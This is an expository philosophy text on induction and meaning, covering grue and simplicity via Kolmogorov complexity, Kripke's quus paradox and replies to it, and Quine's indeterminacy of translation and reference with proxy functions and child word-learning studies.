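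In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors tried to say more precisely what makes a property natural. He represents qualities as points in a space with dimensions such as hue and brightness, and proposes that a natural property fills a *convex* region, which contains every point between any two of its points. Suppose we plot things by their hue and the date someone first examines them. A green emerald first examined in 2039 and a blue one first examined in 2049 are both grue. A fifth of the way from the first point to the second, the date is 2041 and the hue is a fifth of the way from green to blue, which most people would still call green. But a green thing first examined in 2041 is bleen, not grue, so the grue region isn't convex, while the green region is convex whatever the dates.

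Whether a region is convex depends on the choice of dimensions. If a grue speaker drew the map with an axis running from grue to bleen, the grue region would be convex and the green region would not. Gärdenfors takes his dimensions from human perception and culture, so he can explain why green seems more natural to us than grue. He would need a further argument to show that emeralds examined in the future will be green rather than grue.

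Goodman himself thought similarity was too loose a notion to explain much, because any two things are similar in some respect. His *Languages of Art* (1968) uses an example to show how a system of symbols determines which respects matter. Suppose the wavy black line on an electrocardiogram, the chart of a heart's electrical activity, exactly matches the line in a drawing of Mount Fuji by the Japanese artist Hokusai. A doctor reads only the height of the line at each point along the chart, so it is still the same electrocardiogram if a technician reprints it with a thick blue line on larger paper. The same changes would make a different drawing, because the line's thickness and colour may be part of how Hokusai shows the mountain. Goodman called the drawing more *replete*, meaning that more of its features count. Philosophy Now's *Art and Science Reconciled* summarises his wider view that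 art and science both use systems of symbols but structure them differently.

A learner who has only examples may not be able to tell which features matter. Suppose a student watches a cardiologist read a hundred charts from an old pen recorder, which leaves a thinner line when the pen moves fast. Steep strokes are always thin, so everything the cardiologist says fits both a rule about steepness and a rule about thickness. The two rules would give different readings of a chart from a modern printer, so the student has to choose one before she can read it. She can ask the cardiologist which feature matters, but nobody laid down a convention for emeralds that we can consult.

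### Does simplicity break the tie?

"All emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds are green if someone examines them before 2040 and blue otherwise". But someone whose language has the word "grue" instead of "green" would write the second hypothesis as "all emeralds are grue" and need a long sentence for the first. We therefore need a more objective measure of simplicity than the number of words in a favoured language.

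The best-known candidate is *Kolmogorov complexity*, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The complexity of a string of symbols x in a programming language A, K_A(x), is the length of the shortest program in A that prints x. It clearly depends on the language, but a result called the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

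|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A, which is a program in A that can run any program written in B. Suppose this interpreter is 5,000 bits long. Putting it in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) + 5,000. An interpreter for A written in B limits K_B(x) in the same way. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, so it depends on the two languages but not on x.

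A difference of 5,000 bits hardly matters for a string whose shortest program is a billion bits long, but it can determine which of two short hypotheses is shorter. Suppose the green hypothesis takes 100 bits to write in A and the grue hypothesis takes 125. In B the lengths could be reversed, because each would change by only 25 bits, well within the 5,000-bit limit. If one hypothesis is d bits shorter than another in A, the theorem guarantees only that its advantage in B is at least d − 2c. When c is 5,000, the ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if d is more than 10,000 bits.

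More data often produces a difference that large. For example, the hypothesis that each emerald is green or blue at random, as if by a coin toss, does not predict any particular emerald, so a full description of the data needs one bit for each emerald's colour. After 30,000 green emeralds, this description is about 30,000 bits longer than the one based on the green hypothesis, and the choice between A and B cannot make up the difference.

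The grue hypothesis never falls behind like this, because it predicts the colour of every emerald perfectly until 2040. Whether people have examined ten emeralds or ten million, it stays 25 bits behind green in A and 25 bits ahead in B. Some theories of induction turn lengths into probabilities by halving a hypothesis's initial probability for every extra bit. On such a theory, 25 bits make green about 33.5 million times as likely as grue for someone who uses A, and the reverse for someone who uses B.

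Simplicity can break the tie only after we have chosen a language, so it cannot justify the choice. A colour sensor can detect green without a clock but apparently needs one to detect grue, which seems a good reason to reject B as perverse and build "green" into the language instead of "grue". But this reason relies on what we know about sensors, and a grue speaker will say that our green sensor starts to respond to different things in 2040. Anyone who prefers the shortest explanation of what a trained neural network does also has to choose a language first.

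### 68 + 57

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents a puzzle that he found in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose that Jones has done many sums, but never one with a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she has made a mistake, because in the past she used "plus" and "+" to mean a different function, *quus*:

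x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

All of Jones's past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. The sceptic says that if she wants to use "+" as she did before, perhaps she should answer 5.

Jones can object that she learned a general method, not a list of answers. For example, she can make a heap of 68 marbles and a heap of 57, push them together and count the result. But she has only used the word "count" for a limited number of heaps. Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 for any heap made by combining two others, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. Any further rule she uses to explain "count" can be reinterpreted in the same way.

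Kripke agrees that the sceptic's suggestion is crazy, but he thinks that if it is false, something about Jones must make it false. The sceptic grants that she perfectly remembers everything she has done, thought and felt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists the facts Kripke considers, including a mental image, a distinctive feeling and the grasp of an abstract meaning. He argues that none of them determines that she meant addition. If nothing made Jones mean addition in the past, nothing makes her mean it now. The argument applies equally to every other word, so it implies that nobody means anything by any word.

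Grue and quus have a similar structure, but grue is a problem about what to predict and quus is a problem about what Jones meant. The emerald from 2041 will have some colour, and we can wait and look at it, so for now the evidence only underdetermines the answer. In the quus case, nobody disputes that 68 plus 57 is 125 or that 68 quus 57 is 5. Hearing Jones's next answer would not settle which function she had in mind, because if she says 125, the sceptic can reply that she meant quus and made a mistake. The sceptic grants Jones all the evidence and claims that what she meant is still indeterminate, because there is no fact for the evidence to reveal.

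This is why simplicity helps even less with quus. Addition is the simpler hypothesis about Jones, but simplicity is a reason to choose between hypotheses about some fact, and the sceptic is asking what that fact is. Kripke and the British philosopher Crispin Wright also point out that Jones does not work out what she means by looking for the best explanation of her past sums. She just knows that 125 is the answer that fits. David Lewis thought that addition was more natural to mean than quaddition, and that its naturalness helped make it what Jones meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for Lewis, and reports Paul Boghossian's doubt that any single notion of naturalness covers both properties like green and functions like addition.

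Quus also causes trouble for Goodman's answer to grue. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, considers entrenchment together with Kripke's puzzle and notes how little attention philosophers have paid to entrenchment. "Green" is entrenched because people have often projected it, but all their uses of the word so far are consistent with their having meant grue. Goodman could count uses of the word without asking what people meant by it, but he couldn't then say which emeralds the word will fit in 2041. So his rule for choosing predictions needs an answer to Kripke's question about meaning.

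### What Jones would have said

The most natural reply to the sceptic is that Jones would have said 125 if someone had asked her earlier. On this view, what she means depends on her *dispositions*, her tendencies to respond in certain ways. She can have these without ever showing them, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Like Jackson's treatment of grue, the reply uses counterfactuals to go beyond the cases that came up. It does rule out quus as Kripke first defines it.

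The first of Kripke's three objections is that dispositions are also finite. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. A new version of quus could agree with addition for every pair of numbers that she can handle and give 5 for every other pair. Her dispositions would fit both addition and this new function.

Simon Blackburn answered that ordinary dispositions extend beyond what can happen. We say that a glass would break if someone struck it near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before arriving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Boghossian replied that the glass could be in its present state when it broke, whereas Jones would need something like a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this shows that she has the potential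 to be world champion.

Blackburn also suggested that the answer for a huge number is the one Jones would reach by repeating procedures she already uses. This suggestion has some force, because to add long numbers in columns she only has to handle two digits and a possible carry at a time. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations, and she has a disposition for each. But the sceptic can ask what makes it true that she would use the same 200 answers in the trillionth column. Replying that she is following a rule that treats all columns alike assumes what the dispositions were supposed to explain.

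Kripke's second objection is that dispositions can't account for mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and has made a mistake. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function that leaves out carrying, and 28 is the correct answer.

A dispositional theory might count only the answers that people give in good conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren proposed in 2020 that Jones means addition if, in the vast majority of normal situations, she has a stable disposition to give the sum. She must be clear-headed, and her rate of wrong answers must approach zero as she answers more questions. The encyclopedia objects that Jones could meet these conditions while meaning some quus-like function and getting it wrong, and that Warren could not rule this out without mentioning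 what she means. Warren could presumably deny that this is possible, since he holds that meaning addition consists in having the stable disposition. Smith seems to be a harder case for him. She may be sober, rested and completely stable in her habit of not carrying. She might accept correction from a bad teacher as readily as from a good one, and we could not tell the good teacher from the bad one without knowing what she meant.

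The third objection is that Jones's dispositions show what she will say, but not what she should say. If she is tired and answers 115, she should still have answered 125, given what she meant earlier. Philosophers disagree about how much this objection adds. Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi deny that meaning creates obligations of its own. On their view, a word can apply correctly to some things and incorrectly to others without requiring anybody to speak correctly. Whether someone should speak correctly might depend on whether they want to tell the truth. If these philosophers are right, a theory of meaning only has to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which Smith's case already requires.

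### Can we do without the fact?

Kripke offers a "sceptical solution" on Wittgenstein's behalf. On this view, no fact about Jones makes her mean addition, but other people are entitled to say that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and her mistakes are not bizarre. Being able to say this is useful because, for example, someone who wants to buy five apples needs to know which grocers will go on counting as she does.

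Boghossian and others argue that the solution assumes what it denies. If people can be entitled or not entitled to say "Jones means addition", there must be a rule for using that sentence. Our practice so far fits a rule of saying it when her answers agree with ours, but it also fits a rule of saying it when they agree, until 2040, and when they disagree after that. By the sceptic's own argument, no fact about us decides between these rules, so nothing makes one use of the sentence correct and another incorrect. A defender could follow George Wilson, who thinks the sceptic refutes only one view of meaning facts, in which a speaker picks a standard in advance and attaches a word to it. That would avoid Boghossian's objection, but the defender would again have to say what the meaning facts are.

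Boghossian is sympathetic to the view that facts about the content of thoughts are real and that we cannot explain them in other terms. In 2015 he used the problem of finitude to support it. If no non-semantic fact distinguishes addition from every version of quus, and Jones's thoughts are nevertheless definitely about addition, then the non-semantic facts do not settle what she thinks. Kripke had called this sort of position desperate, because it treats meaning addition as a state of its own kind and leaves its nature "completely mysterious". Colin McGinn objected that Kripke needed to rule out such states but never argued against them. Boghossian has also raised a problem for the position. If Jones follows a rule by inferring what it requires in a particular case, that inference also follows a rule, which she would need another inference to apply.

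Hannah Ginsborg tries to keep the appeal to dispositions and add only one condition. A child who has written 2, 4, 6, 8 writes 10 next and takes 10 to be appropriate. Ginsborg thinks the child can do this without first grasping a rule that makes 10 correct. On her account, to mean addition is to be disposed to give sums and to take each one to be appropriate in this basic way. This avoids Boghossian's regress, because the child does not infer anything from a rule. It also distinguishes Jones from a fragile glass, which is disposed to break but does not take breaking to be appropriate. It is much less clear that the account rules out quus. Jones will only have a sense of what is appropriate for numbers she can think about, so the version of quus that differs from addition only beyond those numbers fits her sense of appropriateness as well as it fits her answers.

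### Ross's argument for an immaterial mind

The philosopher James Ross accepted the sceptic's claim about physical facts and drew the opposite conclusion about meaning. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, puts the argument in three lines:

1. Formal thinking is always determinate.
2. Physical processes never are.
3. So formal thinking cannot be a physical process.

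Formal thinking here includes adding, squaring and drawing a logically valid conclusion. Something is determinate if it has one definite form, such as N × N = N², and no other form that conflicts with it. Ross (1992) supports the second premise in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* with cases like quus, and argues that even infinitely many examples would not determine the function unless they included every possible one. For example, a machine that squared every even number would produce infinitely many correct answers, but they would also fit a function that squares even numbers and gives 5 for odd ones. Ross defends the first premise by arguing that without it we would have to abandon what we teach students about validity and proof, and could not explain what we are doing when we do mathematics.

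Kripke's sceptic and Ross therefore agree that physical facts alone would not make Jones's thoughts definitely about addition. The sceptic concludes that her thoughts are not definitely about addition, while Ross concludes that there is more to her than physical facts. The second premise of Ross's argument must be that physical facts leave it indeterminate which function a machine computes, because if examples merely failed to reveal the function, the machine might still compute a definite one. Anyone who thinks the dispositional theory can be repaired will reject that premise.

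Richard Wein (2013) rejects the first claim. He finds Ross's notion of a "pure" form mysterious and sees no good reason to think that logical thinking needs one. A proof can be valid, and a student can check each step against agreed rules, even if nothing in the student determines what she would have done with numbers too long for her to read. Ross would reply that it is then not fully true that she was adding. That conclusion is strange, but how serious a problem it is depends on whether ordinary arithmetic ever relies on anything more than such checking.

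It is also unclear whether an immaterial part of the mind would help determine the rule. Feser (2013) reports Robert Oerter's objection that Ross is inconsistent about Hilda, a human being who can add. Her sums and her brain are finite and physical, and would fit quus as well as a machine's. Ross can reply that an immaterial aspect of Hilda's thought makes it addition. But Kripke's sceptic was never restricted to physical facts. She could also consider Jones's feelings, mental images and grasp of abstract meanings. Ross still has to explain how one episode of Hilda's thinking, material or not, covers pairs of numbers that she will never think about.

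## Does all the evidence of use settle what words refer to?

Kripke's sceptic asks which function Jones means by "plus". In 1960, two decades before Kripke's book, Quine raised a similar doubt about ordinary nouns. He imagined a translator who knew how speakers would respond in every possible situation. He argued that even this knowledge would not settle whether a foreign word refers to rabbits or to parts of rabbits.

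### A translator with no dictionary

Quine imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider has ever learned, with no interpreter, dictionary or related language to help her. He called this task *radical translation*. She lacks clues like the place names and the later script from Cyprus that Ventris had, but she can ask living speakers questions.

A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess. She can't test it just by waiting for more remarks. Suppose the language has three one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". People say only one of them at a time, so when someone chose "Rabbit", she could not tell that they would also have accepted "Animal". She has to say "Gavagai?" herself and see whether speakers agree.

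For this she needs to recognise "yes" and "no". If people answer her questions with "Evet" or "Yok", she can repeat their own statements back to them to tell which means "yes". It is probably the answer she usually gets.

Quine then defines the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence for a speaker as the set of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it, together with the set that would prompt dissent. A stimulation is a short stretch of input to the senses, such as a changing pattern of light at the eye, so a convincing fake rabbit counts the same as a real one. A man who knows that his brother is away tracking a giraffe will agree that somebody is tracking a giraffe whatever he is looking at, so what he sees doesn't prompt his assent. To find out whether a sight prompts assent, the linguist looks for a change of answer. For example, the speaker dissents before she shows him the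 rabbit and assents afterwards.

"Gavagai" is an *observation sentence*, one that nearly all speakers accept or reject in the same circumstances. Quine thought the linguist could translate such sentences reliably, and could find the words for "and" and "not" from how people assent to longer sentences and their parts. She has to guess at everything else, by cutting sentences into recurring pieces and pairing the pieces with English words. Quine called these pairings *analytical hypotheses*. Together they amount to a decoder, since they give a translation for any number of sentences that nobody has yet uttered.

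### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

Speakers use the sentence "Gavagai" when rabbits are present, but it does not follow that the noun "gavagai" refers to rabbits. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its undetached parts, such as its ears and feet, and a rabbit stage, which is a brief slice of the rabbit's life. Pointing does not settle which of these the noun refers to, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part and a stage of it.

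It seems easy to settle the matter with a question. The linguist points to an ear, then to a foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" apparently can't refer to parts, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But she had to ask the question in the speaker's language, so she must already have translated "same". Three linguists could adjust that translation to suit three views of the noun:

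| Local expression | Rabbits | Undetached parts | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *gavagai* | rabbit | rabbit part | rabbit stage |
| "This is the same *gavagai* as that" | This is the same rabbit as that | This is part of the same rabbit as that | This is a stage of the same rabbit as that |
| "There is one *gavagai* here" | There is one rabbit here | The rabbit parts here belong to one rabbit | The rabbit stages here belong to one rabbit |

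All three predict a "yes" if she points to the ear and the foot, and a "no" if she points to two different rabbits. They also predict that if two rabbits are eating in a clearing, the speaker will deny that there is one gavagai.

The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that a translator should look at how "gavagai" combines with other words. Suppose the local word "tolu" seems to mean "white". People accept "tolu gavagai" when they see a white rabbit, but not when they see a brown rabbit with a white tail. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part" and "tolu" meant "white", they should accept it both times, because the tail is a white rabbit part. A translator who prefers "rabbit part" must translate "tolu" as something like "part of a white animal". But people also call clouds and huts "tolu", so she needs a further adjustment. Evans thought a theory of meaning should explain how speakers understand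 new combinations of familiar words. Speakers seem to use "tolu gavagai" as they do because they attend to whole rabbits, and the translation into parts gives no simpler explanation.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* reports that Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard sided with Quine, arguing that a translator can always make another adjustment, however odd the result. Evans's example makes the translation into parts more complicated. This raises the same question that simplicity raised for grue, which is whether the complication is evidence about what "gavagai" refers to or only a reason to prefer a more convenient dictionary. But nobody has shown that a translator can always find another piecemeal adjustment, so an argument in which every word is adjusted at once is useful.

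### Shifting every reference

Quine's later argument uses a *proxy function*, a one-to-one mapping that replaces each object we talk about with another. Suppose a world contains only a cat named Tabitha, a dog named Fido and a parrot named Polly. Tabitha is asleep and the others are awake. Fido sometimes chases Tabitha, Tabitha sometimes chases Polly, and there is no other chasing. The function f takes Tabitha to Fido, Fido to Polly, and Polly to Tabitha.

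Each name now refers to the proxy of the animal it used to name, and each predicate is true of the proxies of the things it used to be true of.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tabitha" | Tabitha | Fido |
| "Fido" | Fido | Polly |
| "Polly" | Polly | Tabitha |
| "sleeps" is true of | Tabitha | Fido |
| "chases" is true of | Fido and Tabitha; Tabitha and Polly | Polly and Fido; Fido and Tabitha |

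"Tabitha sleeps" was true because "sleeps" applied to Tabitha. It is still true, because "Tabitha" now refers to Fido and "sleeps" now applies to Fido. Fido is awake, but "sleeps" now means "is the proxy of a sleeper". "Fido sleeps" was false and is still false, because "Fido" now refers to Polly and "sleeps" does not apply to Polly. "Polly sleeps" is also false before and after the change.

There are nine sentences of the form "x chases y". On the shifted interpretation, "Fido chases Tabitha" is true because "chases" applies to Polly and Fido, in that order, and "Tabitha chases Polly" is true because "chases" applies to Fido and Tabitha. "Polly chases Fido" was false and is still false, because "chases" does not apply to Tabitha and Polly. The other six are also false on both interpretations.

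The general proof is by induction on the structure of sentences. It starts with the simplest sentences and shows that each way of building a longer one preserves the result. Let f be any one-to-one mapping from the original objects onto the new ones, so that each new object is the proxy of exactly one original object. Sentences such as "something sleeps" contain variables, which work like pronouns, so the proof also covers expressions such as "x sleeps". It shows that an expression is true on the ordinary interpretation with certain objects as the values of its variables if and only if it is true on the shifted interpretation with their proxies as the values.

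1. **Simple expressions.** "x chases y" is true of two objects on the ordinary interpretation exactly when it is true of their proxies on the shifted one, because that is how we defined the shift. The same goes for names and for other predicates. "x is identical to y" also survives, because a one-to-one mapping never gives two objects the same proxy.
2. **"Not" and "and".** "Not A" is true exactly when A is false, and "A and B" exactly when both A and B are true. If A and B keep their truth values, so do these.
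3. **"Something".** If some object d makes A true on the ordinary interpretation, its proxy f(d) makes A true on the shifted one. In the other direction, if some new object e makes A true on the shifted interpretation, e is the proxy of an old object, and that object makes A true on the ordinary one.

"Or", "if" and "everything" can all be defined from these. A complete sentence has no variables left to fill, so it is true on one interpretation if and only if it is true on the other.

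With three animals there are 3! = 6 such mappings of the animals to one another. With twenty there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18. An analyst can solve a substitution cipher because almost every wrong key turns a long message into nonsense. Here, though, every mapping leaves the wording of every sentence unchanged and keeps every true sentence true, so adding more sentences rules out none of them.

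The proof applies to a language built from names, predicates, "not", "and" and "something". Phrases such as "necessarily" and "believes that" need separate treatment. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam later extended the construction to cover what would be true in other possible situations.

Quine's own examples use less arbitrary proxies. "Tabitha" could refer to the whole universe apart from the cat, if "sleeps" is true of whatever is left when you remove a sleeper from the universe. Kemp (2017), in *Is Everything a Set?*, points out that a theory that recognised both objects and their complements before this change recognises the same things after it, and only what its words refer to is different. Kemp can therefore understand why someone might say that the two versions amount to the same thing.

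### What if Everest did not exist?

Quine said that the sentences keep not only their truth values but also their links to experience and their logical connections with one another. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, denies that they keep either the links or the connections. His function f maps London to Mount Everest, Everest to the moon, the moon to London, and everything else to itself. "London is foggy" then becomes "f(London) is such that its f-inverse is foggy". Here f(London) is Everest, and the f-inverse of Everest is London, because f maps London to Everest.

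The two sentences are true on the same days. But suppose someone in a London fog finds excellent but misleading evidence that Everest never existed. She will still agree that London is foggy, but she won't agree to the longer sentence because she no longer believes that f(London) exists. So the same experiences would not always lead her to accept both sentences, and by Quine's standards they are not equally good translations.

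One repair is to use proxies that nobody could doubt, such as numbers. Reynolds replies that Quine thought experience could in principle lead us to revise even mathematics. The conclusion would also be much weaker, since "London" could then refer only to London or to something whose existence no experience could properly call into question. A more promising repair is to let f(London) be Everest if Everest exists and London otherwise. Then the sceptic about Everest can accept both sentences. But their logical connections still differ, because she can infer from the longer sentence that something is f(London), which she can't infer directly from "London is foggy".

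Reynolds considers a reply he credits to the philosopher Alexander George. According to this reply, the extra inferences would appear even if f mapped every object to itself, so they can't be evidence about what "London" refers to. Reynolds answers that Quine still has to eliminate these inferences, because Quine's argument that reference is unsettled depends on the rival translations being equally good.

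This seems right as a criticism of Quine's own argument for the conclusion. It is a weaker objection to the argument about the three animals, in which nobody replaces "Tabitha sleeps" with a longer sentence. People keep saying the same words in response to the same experiences, and only the theorist's account of what the words refer to changes. To reject that account, Reynolds has to assume that an account of reference is no better than the translations it produces. Quine could hardly deny this, because he held that only whole sentences connect directly with evidence, but a defender of proxy functions who does not share that view can.

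Dirk Greimann argues that Quine draws the wrong conclusion from proxy functions. Suppose that use alone determines what "Fido" refers to, and that to be Fido is to be what people point to when they truly say "This is Fido". Both the dog and the region of space and time he occupies meet this condition. "Fido" is then ambiguous in the same way as "the book written by Kant", since Kant wrote several. Quine followed Bertrand Russell in analysing names as descriptions. On Russell's account, "the F is G" means that there is exactly one F and that it is G. Since more than one thing is Fido, "Fido is a dog" would be false, and so would nearly everything else we say. Greimann takes this to refute the premise that use alone determines reference.

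Greimann's argument counts the dog and the region as two things that fit one condition. But the proxy-function argument produces two interpretations, and each has exactly one Fido. In the small world above, "exactly one thing is Fido" is true on the ordinary interpretation because of the dog and on the shifted one because of the parrot. A follower of Quine can say that a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable interpretation, and "Fido is a dog" passes that test. Greimann's objection still succeeds against anyone who accepts his account of what it takes to be Fido, so Quine would have to reject that account.

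### Words and whole sentences

Quine made two claims that readers often confuse. One is the *inscrutability of reference*, which he later said he should have called indeterminacy of reference. On this view, different interpretations of the words in a sentence can offset one another and leave the sentence as a whole unaffected. Quine argued for this "from below", starting with the parts of sentences. He thought the claim was trivial once pointed out, and he gave a real example. To count five oxen in Japanese, a speaker puts a short word called a classifier between the number and the noun. If we take the classifier as part of the number, the noun refers to individual oxen, and the phrase means "five oxen". If we attach it to the noun instead, the noun refers to cattle in general, and the phrase means "five head of cattle". Both readings fit the way speakers use the whole phrase.

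The other claim, the *indeterminacy of translation*, is that two complete translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and yet give translations of whole sentences that are not equivalent, even loosely. One manual might translate a foreign sentence as a true one and the other as a false one. "Gavagai" does not illustrate this claim, although it has become the usual example, because it is an observation sentence and Quine thought that "Lo, a rabbit" was a firm translation of it as a whole.

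Quine's argument for the indeterminacy of translation, the argument "from above", starts from whole theories. He held that scientific claims are tested against experience together, not one at a time, so scientists can keep almost any claim if they change others. Different theories may therefore fit all possible observations. For example, one physicist can explain certain measurements by saying that space is curved, while another can say that space is flat and that a universal force shrinks and stretches measuring rods as they move. Suppose that two linguists believe the first theory and have translated the local observation sentences. One interprets the local physicists as saying that space is curved, and the other interprets them as saying that space is flat and a force acts on the rods. The linguists will translate many theoretical sentences in conflicting ways, but they will predict the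 same readings and the same assents and dissents.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Kirk thinks this argument gives no independent support for the indeterminacy of translation. If matching observation sentences is the only thing that can make a translation correct, then translation is already indeterminate, whether or not there are rival physical theories. If something else can also make it correct, rival theories do not show that it is indeterminate. The dilemma is a good one, because even if two physical theories fit the same measurements, whether the local physicists *believe* in curved space might depend on facts about them that the measurements leave out.

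The indeterminacy claim is also hard to test because Quine is vague about what makes a translation manual correct. Late in his career he said that the only thoroughly factual matter was how well a manual promotes fluent conversation and successful negotiation. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, imagines a program that translates German perfectly except that it puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. The program would be very valuable, because a secretary could delete the extra words, but all its translations are wrong, so usefulness can't be the whole test. Quine also said that a translator must weigh strange beliefs against complicated grammar, but gave no rule for doing so. Bostrom concludes that the thesis is vague to the extent that the evidence is vague.

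### Is there a fact that the evidence misses?

The American linguist Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had only found a case of underdetermination. Every scientific theory goes beyond the evidence for it, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Chomsky saw no reason to treat a theory about what somebody means any differently.

Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the point. Once we accept a theory of nature, we take the facts about trees to be settled, even if another theory would have fitted the evidence as well. But accepting that theory does not settle translation. Two linguists could agree about every particle in the universe and still use different translation manuals, and Quine held that nothing in the physics they share would make either manual the right one. He was also a *physicalist*, who thought there can be no difference of any kind without a physical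 difference. A gas, for example, has a definite temperature because the motion of its molecules determines one. If the physical facts do not determine a translation, then on Quine's view there is no fact about which translation is right.

The reply would succeed if all the facts about nature left translation open. But Quine argues in detail only that behaviour leaves it open, and behaviour is a small part of nature. A speaker's brain might contain a mechanism that tracks whole rabbits as they move and triggers the word "gavagai". That would be a physical fact, and it seems relevant to what the word refers to. Quine excluded such facts because people learn a language entirely from what others do and say, and count as competent if they respond as others do. He compared speakers to bushes trimmed to the same shape, with quite different branches inside.

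This explains how we judge that someone speaks a language, but it doesn't show that meaning consists only of the evidence we use to judge. A medical student learns to recognise measles from rashes and fevers, but measles is the viral infection that causes them. Quine could answer that words, unlike viruses, exist to be understood, and that a difference in meaning that could never affect any conversation would be no difference at all. Quine needs this extra premise to get from underdetermination to indeterminacy, and many linguists and psychologists reject it.

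George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, finds a different basis for Quine's conclusion. On George's reading, Quine held that to say what a foreigner's word refers to is just to say which of our words we pair it with in a manual that fits what people do. If two manuals fit equally well, there is no further fact that could make either one wrong. If reference were instead a natural relation between a word and a thing, as fatherhood is between two people, it would hold or not hold whatever the evidence shows, and Quine could not claim that there is no fact of the matter. George adds that Quine assumes his view of reference more than he argues for it. Someone who thinks a word can have a real connection with a rabbit is unlikely to give up that belief without an argument.

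George also doubts that Quine can describe his own evidence. All of it rests on assent and dissent, which must be publicly observable. Assent can't be agreement in the speaker's mind, because nobody can observe that. Quine once suggested identifying assent with activity in the muscle fibres that move the body and produce speech, but people can follow a conversation without seeing anyone's muscle fibres. If we can only pick out assent by taking the speaker to agree, the data already contain some interpretation before translation starts.

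### What does "rabbit" refer to in English?

The argument applies even to two people who speak the same language. Suppose Smith speaks English exactly as Quine does. Quine can pair Smith's word "rabbit" with his own "rabbit", or use a proxy function to pair it with something else. He says there is no fact about which pairing is right, yet he also says that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. Since Smith could say the same things about Quine, this looks like a contradiction.

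Quine answers that reference is relative to a translation manual, or to the *background language* into which the manual translates. George distinguishes this relativity from indeterminacy. Reference would be relative in Quine's sense even if there were only one correct way to pair Smith's words with ours. If there are several, it is also indeterminate. Quine does not translate within his own language. "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" is a triviality that any English speaker will accept, much like "'Rabbits eat grass' is true if and only if rabbits eat grass". To ask whether his word might refer to something else, Quine has to use some language, and he takes the words of that language at face value while he asks.

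The answer removes the contradiction, but it does not help to choose between interpretations. "Refers" is itself a predicate, so a proxy function can shift it along with the rest, and "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" stays true, just as "Tabitha sleeps" did. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock consider this a reason to reject Quine's whole position, because people seem to know what they mean without studying their own behaviour. On Quine's view, speakers can repeat that they mean rabbits by "rabbit", but they cannot know anything that would rule out the alternatives.

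### How children learn nouns

Quine had a theory of how children end up agreeing with their parents even though the evidence leaves so much open. Glanzberg explains in *Quine on Reference and Quantification* that, for Quine, a child who says "Mama" may only be responding to another appearance of Mama, without yet referring to one lasting person. Quine thought reference begins with nouns such as "apple", which a child can use only if she knows what makes something a single apple. He thought she learns this along with the grammar of plurals, articles and words like "same".

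The psychologists Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke tested this idea in 1991 with two-year-olds, many of whom had not yet mastered that grammar. An experimenter showed a child an unfamiliar solid object, such as a T-shaped pipe fitting, and said, "This is my blicket." The child then had to choose the blicket from a fitting of the same shape in a different material and some loose pieces of the original material. On other trials the experimenter named a soft substance, such as hair gel, arranged in a distinctive shape, and the child chose between the same substance in a different shape and a different substance in the same shape. The children usually went by shape for the solid objects and by material for the soft substances. Those who did not yet use the relevant grammar made the same distinction, which is evidence against Quine's account of where it comes from.

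Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel (1988) showed three- and four-year-olds pictures of objects with a noticeable part, gave them a new word, and asked whether it named the whole object or only the part. The children chose the whole about four times in five when they had no name for the object, as with lungs, but chose the part more than half the time when they already had one, as with a fire engine. Children apparently expect a new noun to name a whole object unless they already have a name for it.

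Some of these expectations depend on the language. Japanese nouns do not distinguish things that can be counted from stuff that cannot. Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner (1997) found that Japanese and American children both went by shape when an object was complicated, such as a kitchen tool. When it was a simple lump of solid material, the American children still tended to go by shape, while the Japanese children were divided.

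These biases explain why people agree. Two children who hear the same pipe fitting called a "blicket" will apply the word to the same things afterwards, because both tend to generalise by shape. But the experiments do not rule out Quine's alternatives. If "blicket" referred to undetached parts of T-shaped fittings, the child should still point to the new fitting and not to the loose pieces, because the loose pieces are not parts of a T. When Markman and Wachtel's children chose "the whole thing", interpreting the result depended on how we understood their words for "whole" and "part", and a rival translation would adjust those words too. Quine himself thought that people first came to speak of bodies, because of similarities that we perceive from birth.

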